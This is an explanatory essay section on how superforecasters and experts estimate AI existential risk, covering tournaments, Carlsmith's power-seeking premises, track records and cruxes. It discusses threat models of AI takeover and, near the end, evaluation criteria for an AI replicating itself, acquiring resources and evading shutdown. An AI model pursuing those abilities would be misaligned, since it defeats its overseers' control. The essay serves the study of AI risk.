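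The field's immaturity also counts against confident predictions of disaster, including the one in the book's title. Alchemists couldn't reliably predict which mixtures would cure a patient or which would kill one. If researchers understand AI so badly that their reassurances deserve little weight, the chance of a flaw in an argument for near-certain doom must be well above 5%, and correcting for that lowers a 99% estimate considerably.

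Yudkowsky and Soares reply that someone who knows no chemistry can still be sure an alchemist won't brew an elixir of immortality, because almost no mixture is one. Likewise, if only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI might end up with would leave people alive, then not knowing how to choose its goals is a reason to expect extinction. This argument works only if the fraction is that small, which is one of the things the experts disagree about. If LeCun is right that engineers can design AI to be controllable, the fraction is much larger, and developers can aim for goals within it.

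## How have forecasters weighed the arguments of experts and sceptics?

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics and no more than a few years ahead. Few of them specialise in AI, so they approach the risk argument much as a careful layperson would, by reading what the two sides have written. Unlike most laypeople, they have practised turning such reading into probabilities and then finding out how accurate those probabilities were.

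In three studies in 2022 and 2023, researchers asked superforecasters to assess the case for an AI catastrophe. Each time, the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk was well below that of the people making the case, and few people on either side changed their minds after months of argument.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the superforecasting pioneer Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament from June to October 2022 on threats to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. She has almost certainly swapped the two figures, because her AI results include 88 superforecasters.

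Participants went through four stages, in which they made their own forecasts and then refined them by arguing with team-mates. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts.

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they used "reciprocal scoring" for forecasts about years after 2030. Each forecaster also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored best. The organisers gave further prizes for well-argued reasons, so participants had an incentive to explain themselves to people who disagreed.

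These are the median answers on AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years ("catastrophe") | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 ("extinction") | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

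The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and least about nuclear war. The experts' estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for an AI catastrophe by then was nearly six times as high.

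Neither outcome is the same as an existential catastrophe, because neither includes a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose power to AI. Several teams argued that AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another that an AI would have as little reason to exterminate distant tribes as raccoons. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, but they don't show whether the survivors would still control their future. Nobody asked these forecasters how likely an existential catastrophe is, but they would probably have given a higher figure than the low ones they gave for these two outcomes.

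The superforecasters also thought AI risk deserved attention despite giving it a low probability. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The exception was a question about dividing $50 billion in an imaginary world that had spent nothing so far. Superforecasters ranked AI second to nuclear weapons on that question, but only in the survey held after the tournament.

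#### Why so few people changed their minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If each group had treated the other as its equal in judgement, the equal weight view would have required both to change their opinions substantially.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions so distant that they will never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. They report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme answers about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. That fits the idea that worried people mostly talk to each other, but it's weaker evidence that they are wrong about AI. The paper's explanation also applies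 to the sceptics, who were equally safe from embarrassment and changed their views just as little.

Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the sceptics. The superforecasters who scored in the top fifth of all participants gave a median estimate of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the experts in the top fifth, of whom there were only five, gave a median of 0.24%. But Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they knew from years of shared discussions. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. A forecaster could therefore score well by knowing the other superforecasters, without knowing any more about AI.

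The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT's release, so the superforecasters may have been out of date. The blogger Scott Alexander considers this in *The Extinction Tournament* and notes that the institute asked a few of them again in May 2023, after the release of the much more capable GPT-4, and that most kept their estimates.

### Where superforecasters part company with Carlsmith

In the second study, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters review Carlsmith's argument that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and asked them about each of its six premises separately. Some of the superforecasters had expertise in AI. The reviewers wrote their reviews alone, then discussed the questions online, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

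Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares the superforecasters' medians with his original figures. As before, each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems (advanced AI that can plan and understands the value of power) by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
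| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do great harm | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

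The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. They expected the technology sooner and thought it would be harder to make safe. Multiplying the probabilities of those premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three premises, the same calculation gives 0.5% for the superforecasters, one-fiftieth of Carlsmith's 25%.

If Carlsmith adopted the superforecasters' first three figures and kept his own last three, his estimate would double to about 10%. If he adopted only their last three, it would fall to about 0.1%. So the disagreement is about what happens after people deploy dangerous systems, not about when advanced AI will arrive or whether developers will struggle to give it the right goals. Superforecasters expect those systems to do less harm, and think humanity is very unlikely to fail to stop them.

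Carlsmith regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, and being good at predicting elections doesn't make anyone a special authority on that. Using his 95% for this premise instead of the superforecasters' figure would more than double the product of their estimates, but the result would still be only about 0.5%.

That product is only 0.2% if we use their own figure for the sixth premise, although their overall estimate was 1%. The difference isn't necessarily a mistake, since the median of a group's overall estimates needn't equal the product of its medians for each premise. But it could reflect what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people judge each step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Someone who cautiously gave 50% to each of six premises would arrive at 1.6%, even if they would say 10% when asked directly. The direct answer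 isn't necessarily more accurate, since a vivid story can seem more likely than its parts.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly. He found few of the reviewers' written arguments persuasive, and he doubted that their record on short-term questions justified deferring to them about 2070. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people are less worried than he is. But he accepts that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least a little less worried.

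### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

After the tournament, the institute wanted to know whether the two sides would still disagree if they focused on AI and had more time. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were sceptics, made up of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the other eleven were "concerned" participants, all domain experts.

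For eight weeks, the participants read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and revised their forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small convergence came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

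These sceptics had clearly engaged with the arguments, since they had spent 80 hours on them, and both groups could summarise each other's reasoning well. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *#200* by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. The sceptics' responses show that capable people can understand the case for AI risk and still put the probability close to one in a thousand, although eleven people chosen for their scepticism can't show how a typical expert would respond to the same amount of study.

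The definition of existential catastrophe may have kept the sceptics' figure low. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. It left out a rich world in which a billion people lived under AI systems that held all the power.

### A dispute about when, but not about when AGI arrives

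The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar forecasts of AI's capabilities, though many outsiders would expect them to disagree. The institute asked for the probability that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. So the typical sceptic expects AI to surpass people at almost all mental work this century, but expects people to remain in charge for some 350 years afterwards.

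Some sceptics thought power would pass slowly to AI because an AI would need strong physical capabilities, as well as the ability to think, to change the world. Others expected a long tail of tasks that still required people. Narayanan and Kapoor give similar reasons for a slow transfer, though few of their readers would infer a date as late as 2450.

A survey of participants after the 2022 tournament shows the same pattern. The organisers asked them about the risk of extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. AGI here means cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world as much. Hadshar compares their answers with the forecasts the same people gave during the tournament.

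| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 9 to 1 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 to 1 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 to 1 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrows only a little when both assume that AGI arrives by 2070, so different AGI timelines explain only a small part of it. It narrows much more when the forecasts cover another century. The experts expected most of the danger within a few decades of AGI, whereas the superforecasters put two-thirds of it after 2100. The ratios are rough, because only 78 superforecasters and about 23 experts answered and most of their medians are round numbers.

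The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report also estimated a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, if AGI arrived by 2070. They gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then, so this scenario alone implies a risk of about 2.4%, more than twice their overall estimate for power-seeking AI by 2070.

#### How much do the groups agree about the next thousand years?

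In the collaboration, the institute also asked how likely AI was to cause severe harm over the next 1,000 years. The median estimate was 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger, concluded that even the sceptics expect things to go badly, but think it will take longer.

The longer period explains only part of the difference. The 30% covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10, and some of these outcomes are much milder than an existential catastrophe. If a 0.12% risk by 2100 continued at the same rate, it would come to less than 2% over 1,000 years. To reach 30%, the sceptics must think that the danger will grow after 2100, that milder disasters are far more likely than extinction, or both. Their date of 2450 suggests that they do expect the danger to grow, but the medians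 aren't enough to show how much of the difference this explains.

Even so, the sceptics' answers conflict with the common assumption that more time will make AI safe. They expect humanity to have centuries to learn to control AI, but still see a substantial chance that it will do severe harm. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

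A government that accepted the sceptics' dates would still have good reason to fund safety research, but much less reason to halt AI development this year. If the concerned group's median date of 2045 is right, that research may be starting too late.

### What would change their minds by 2030

The institute asked both groups to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. It wanted questions that would be answered by 2030, so that people could learn from the answers before they knew whether the catastrophe would happen.

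One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If so, the typical sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. If not, the concerned group would be less worried, because AI would have progressed for several years without developing the dangerous abilities they expected.

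This finding would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, but in 2023 they gave it only about a 1% chance. Before knowing the result, a sceptic would therefore expect it to raise their estimate by about 0.01 percentage points (1% of a 0.9-point increase). The institute ranked cruxes by this kind of calculation, which combines the size of a change with its probability. On average, it expected the METR question to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

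Different expectations for the 2020s were not the main reason the two sides disagreed. AI's economic effects and its progress on many ordinary tasks, which feature in most public arguments about AI, were also weak cruxes. The concerned group cared most about whether research on giving AI the right goals would succeed, while the sceptics cared most about whether new lethal technologies would appear or an AI would demonstrably seek power. An answer to one side's biggest question might therefore not persuade the other.

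Both groups did agree that they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. The institute thinks this is probably because people would assume their peers had seen surprising new evidence. It could also be conformity, in which case a shift in opinion would persuade people even if nothing had happened to justify it.

Karger had hoped to find better cruxes, but a single question can rarely settle a large dispute. If both sides knew of a question that could, and agreed on how likely each answer was and what it would mean, they would already disagree less.

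### The habits behind the low numbers

The superforecasters' written reasons show three habits that would lower almost anyone's estimate of AI risk. These habits work well on ordinary questions, but each has a weakness when the question is about something unprecedented.

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened before. Alexander shows that this works well for natural pandemics. Both groups in the tournament could draw on centuries of records, and their forecasts were fairly close. The forecasts diverged on events with no precedent, such as a global nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. The sceptics in the collaboration started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. One tournament team thought extinction very unlikely on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate".

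But using a base rate means deciding which past events are similar. The concerned group also drew a base rate from the spread of humans across the world, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The record is reassuring if AI is another new technology, but terrible if it's more like a new and cleverer species. Counting past cases can't settle which comparison is right, because that depends on whether AI systems will have goals of their own and the ability to act on them, which is what the risk argument is about.

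Forecasters also tend to discount people whose predecessors were wrong. One team gave less weight to those who expect AGI soon because of the field's "extreme uncertainty" and "lack of real experts". Another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Past optimism is a good reason to doubt early dates, since people have made many bad predictions of imminent AGI. Uncertainty and a lack of experts don't favour either side, because if nobody is an expert, those who think AGI is far away should also lose some influence. Neither reason is evidence about whether AGI would be safe.

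Superforecasters also distrust long theoretical arguments. In the collaboration, the concerned group gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments help predict the future. The sceptics were prepared to change their minds if real AI systems showed the predicted dangers.

Distrusting long theoretical arguments is sensible, because an error at any step can ruin the conclusion. But a long argument isn't necessarily improbable. Tournament teams described several ways AI might cause disaster, including engineered diseases, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains, and a catastrophe would need only one of them. Waiting for a demonstration of the danger is also safe only if the first serious one leaves people time to respond. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave his abstract premise about the difficulty of building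 safe systems a higher probability than he did, so they were less hostile to theory than this distrust suggests.

The third habit is to expect society to respond. Some teams predicted that governments would regulate AI once it became dangerous, that nobody would let it control nuclear weapons, and that people would fight back. "A human will always be kept in the loop", one forecaster wrote. Another team warned that forecasters tend to underestimate defence when they have no base rate. This habit probably explains much of why superforecasters gave a 5% probability to Carlsmith's premise that harm would grow until humanity lost power. The habit has a lot of historical support, because people who extrapolate a danger often forget that others will notice it too.

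Other tournament participants gave reasons why the response might fail. Armed forces want to react faster to a suspected nuclear attack, so they have a motive to hand decisions to machines. Companies may do the same because AI is cheaper and more convenient. One careless developer could cause a disaster even if all the others were careful. People may also discount the danger because it sounds strange. Some participants also thought an AI might become much more capable before anyone could respond.

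The institute lists this disagreement about society's response among those that divide the groups, along with how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be to kill everyone. None of these is a technical question that a machine-learning expert could look up. Alexander, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, found some of the superforecasters' reported arguments so weak that he was reluctant to defer to them. He still lowered his estimate to 20–25%, because they had good records and he could find no obvious flaw in their incentives.

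### Who took part and who paid

Some of the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters may reflect membership of the effective altruism movement, which was already worried about AI, rather than any knowledge of AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers had advertised the tournament on the movement's main online forum.

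A reader commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, because most academics would find it odd to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world. If so, the 3% estimate of extinction is higher than a representative group of experts would have given. Nobody tested the participants' personalities, so this remains a guess.

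Doubts about competence apply to both groups. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants. He thought 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly, and that he would have got further by concentrating on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled a team-mate who said humanity couldn't die out unless God decided to end the world. Taking the median is fairly robust to a few absurd answers, but it doesn't correct for a general lack of knowledge.

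The reading material may also have influenced participants. It included seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. A participant who put the risk of extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's estimate of 10% as the most extreme respectable answer and stayed below it. That would have lowered the highest forecasts, and the four 5% estimates may have raised the lowest. In the organisers' survey of the public, a change of format altered the median almost a millionfold, which shows how strong such effects can be, though people who forecast regularly should be less susceptible to them.

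For the collaboration, the institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not measure how far apart experts and superforecasters normally are. It found the concerned participants through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the study. The concerned participants' answers are best read as the opinion of that network.

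Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to review Carlsmith's report. It had reasons to want a high estimate of the risk, since Carlsmith was one of its research analysts and it had spent heavily on reducing AI risk. But the estimate was 1%, and Carlsmith published the result, so the funding is unlikely to have raised the estimate much.

The tournament's superforecasters weren't clearly better judges of AI than its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

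### Skilled forecasters with higher numbers

Some forecasters with strong records give higher estimates. Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters, some of them superforecasters, and it invited most of its members because of their records on public forecasting sites. One of its founders is Nuño Sempere, the critic of bias among people who worry about AI. In 2022, eleven members estimated the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe prevented the development of such AI. Their combined estimate was 25%.

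Samotsvety's forecasters also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave 6% on the same assumption. Samotsvety's question included every kind of AI catastrophe, whereas Good Judgment's was only about out-of-control AGI, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Comparing Samotsvety's 25% with the tournament's 0.38% for extinction would be more misleading, since an AI takeover needn't kill anyone.

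Samotsvety's members had prepared for the question better than most tournament participants could. Most had at least skimmed Carlsmith's report, and the group discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some expertise in AI. This could mean that forecasters become more worried when they study the argument closely, but the sceptics in the collaboration spent 80 hours on the subject without becoming more worried.

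Selection is another possible explanation. Samotsvety had recruited some members through friends, and it acknowledged that this tilted the group towards effective altruism. To check the effect, it calculated separate estimates for the five forecasters who hadn't been deeply involved in the movement before they joined. They put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 14%, compared with 25% for the whole group, and the chance of an existential catastrophe after AGI at 23%, compared with 38%. The community therefore seems to account for part of the difference. But five forecasters is a very small sample, and all five had spent time with worried colleagues by then.

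The combined figure also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagreed. Their estimates of the chance of a takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, even though they had good track records, belonged to the same group and had mostly read the same report.

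## Has either side's forecasting record earned it more trust?

Nobody can score forecasts about 2100 yet, but people on both sides of the dispute also made forecasts about the 2020s, and many of those can now be scored. Goldman thought a record like this might be the best evidence of expertise a layperson can get. Most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve in these years, whatever they thought of the danger. Their records don't yet show which side is better at judging whether AI will be catastrophic.

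### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the scores. On AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
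|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. A likelihood ratio measures how much this should change the mind of a reader who had no idea which group understood AI progress better. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' forecasts would fit the outcomes about 65 times as well as the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so they should count as closer to one surprise than four. Comparing the column averages instead gives a ratio of about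 2.5, which would raise the reader's confidence in the experts from 50% to about 70%.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had forecast $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The experts had also predicted more progress than the superforecasters on AI, where their forecasts proved more accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general tendency among specialists to expect rapid progress in their own field.

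Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would fall at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. So this was a poor test of whether anyone can foresee a sudden change, the ability that matters most for AI risk.

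The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants in this tournament were more or less worried about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens the argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates because of their records, but it doesn't support the worried side either.

A modest relationship could still exist. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and luck has a large effect on anyone's score over so few. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review, recommends running frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to learn which kinds of forecaster to trust about the more distant future. The review is probably right that this would identify the best forecasters of AI progress, but the Institute's data has so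 far not shown that they would also be the best judges of catastrophe.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he has, that will be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress, with a likelihood ratio of nine to one. If he hasn't, that will hardly count against the experts, because they gave that outcome a 91% chance and superforecasters gave it 99%.

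### How AI researchers have done

AI researchers have a longer record. In 2016 and again in 2022, AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded both sets of answers in 2023.

The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 did very well. Their dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. They correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

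The 2022 group forecast badly, although it had six more years of evidence. AI reached nine of the milestones sooner than these researchers expected and none later. They had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. AI had already reached three of the nine when the researchers answered, including beating top players at poker. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended, reached another five. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

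Alexander suspects that the first group was partly lucky. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years further away. Someone who says "about six years" whenever a task sounds moderately hard may be right once by luck, but will be wrong if they repeat it later. The 2016 answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. Researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when asked about every occupation. Many of them had probably never worked out a view.

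Experienced forecasters also find AI difficult. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule, but by a smaller margin on the AI questions (a score difference of 0.88) than overall (1.25). The AI questions may simply have been harder.

Two accounts of Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting contest disagree about whether researchers or superforecasters did better. Starting in 2021, Steinhardt asked people to predict how well AI would do on MATH and other tests over the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters' predictions were the furthest below the results, and that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year while the superforecasters had not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the opposite ranking, with experts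 further off than forecasters. But in the sentence it quotes, Steinhardt says only that progress was faster than forecasters expected, which doesn't support the ranking. The two accounts agree that both groups' predictions were too low.

### The 2026 expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began monthly surveys of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the panel's forecasts predict much slower progress than company leaders who warn that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' answers comes from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the panel's median doesn't show how widely their opinions range.

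In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The results appear in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). AGI meant a system on sale that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, with running costs no more than five times the cost of human labour.

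The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

A headline saying that experts expect AGI in 2050 would leave out the condition. These answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rising to 50% in the late 2050s. They are also harder to interpret because panellists were predicting each other's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, after readers objected to how it presented the answers to another question of this kind. The blogger titotal published a full account of the error.

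The panel's short-term forecasts are easier to check, and they have been too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

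This example is less dramatic than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one.

A second example is harder to dismiss. METR measures the length of the software tasks an AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Within 18 days, the record had risen by most of what both groups expected for the rest of the year.

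The experts also gave 2030 as the median date for eight-hour tasks, while superforecasters said 2028. Going from just over three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts, since they now give the earlier date for both eight-hour tasks and AGI.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

People have also overestimated AI, sometimes badly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Anyone who trusted this forecast because of his position in the field would have been seriously misled.

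Geoffrey Hinton made a similar mistake in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ them. A radiologist does more than read scans, and a hospital can't replace one just because a program does well on a test. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this gap between invention and adoption. Hinton's mistake is a good reason to doubt his forecasts of how quickly AI will change an occupation, but he may still be right that AI systems much more capable than people would be hard to control.

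In a recent example, the *AI 2027* project has judged that real progress was slower than in its scenario. That counts against the scenario's pace, but the forecasters had never been certain of it. According to 80,000 Hours, they gave roughly a 25% chance that AI systems better than the best human programmers would arrive in 2027. An event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen, so it would be only weak evidence against the forecasters if such systems didn't arrive that year.

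These mistakes don't cancel out the underestimates of the 2020s, because the forecasts were about different things. Simon's was about machines that could do everything, Hinton's was about a profession, and the tournament's were mostly about test scores. Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate test scores, while some of the best-known overestimates were about what AI would do outside tests. Someone could reasonably expect AI to keep beating forecasts on benchmarks but its effects on society to come later than forecast.

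### What a wrong forecast of progress does to the risk

Most of these errors are about when AI will be able to do something, so they bear mainly on timelines. Correcting them can have very little effect on a sceptic's estimate of the risk. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of an existential catastrophe. If all of that risk comes from such AI, a sceptic who became certain that it would arrive by 2100 would raise their estimate only to about 0.13%.

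In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the participants directly how various events by 2030 would affect their estimates. The table gives the median sceptic's answers. The researchers calculated the last column from the participants' other answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk by 2100 if it does | Risk by 2100 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
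| AI can reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous unsolved mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 0.12% |
| AI causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 3% | 0.25% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can plan its own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down | 1% | 1.00% | 0.10% |

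If AI had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the typical sceptic's risk estimate would barely have changed, and the concerned participants' median would have fallen from about 24% to 20%. Both groups had already allowed for very capable AI, so further evidence of its capability would not have changed their main disagreement.

Fast AI progress matters more to sceptics whose doubts rest on how long a catastrophe would take. One, whom the researchers call James, wrote that the risk would look substantially different over the next few centuries, because it would take a long time to build AGI, longer for it to become misaligned, and longer still for it to kill everyone. If AGI arrives in 2035 instead of 2090, the later steps could happen over 55 more years before 2100. Sceptics who reason like James should therefore raise their risk estimates when AI keeps beating forecasts.

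The sceptics' low estimates also came partly from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. AI test scores have changed quickly, which is some evidence against applying that assumption to AI research. It is weaker evidence against applying it to governments, factories and armies, where a loss of human control would have to take place.

### What the sceptics said would move them

Of the questions in the table, the last would have raised the sceptics' estimate most. The researchers asked whether by 31 December 2030 METR, then called ARC Evals, "or a project with similar objectives" would find that the most advanced AI models can:

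1. "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication"
2. obtain resources effectively
3. "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'"

For the first ability, the AI must produce detailed, workable plans for copying itself without direct human help, but it doesn't have to carry them out. For the second, it must obtain for itself what it needs to run and replicate. For the third, it must resist attempts to shut it down outside a controlled environment. The evaluators must find all three abilities in real conditions or in tests that closely simulate those conditions, and they decide what counts as effective. If evaluators disagree, a panel of experts determines what most of them believe.

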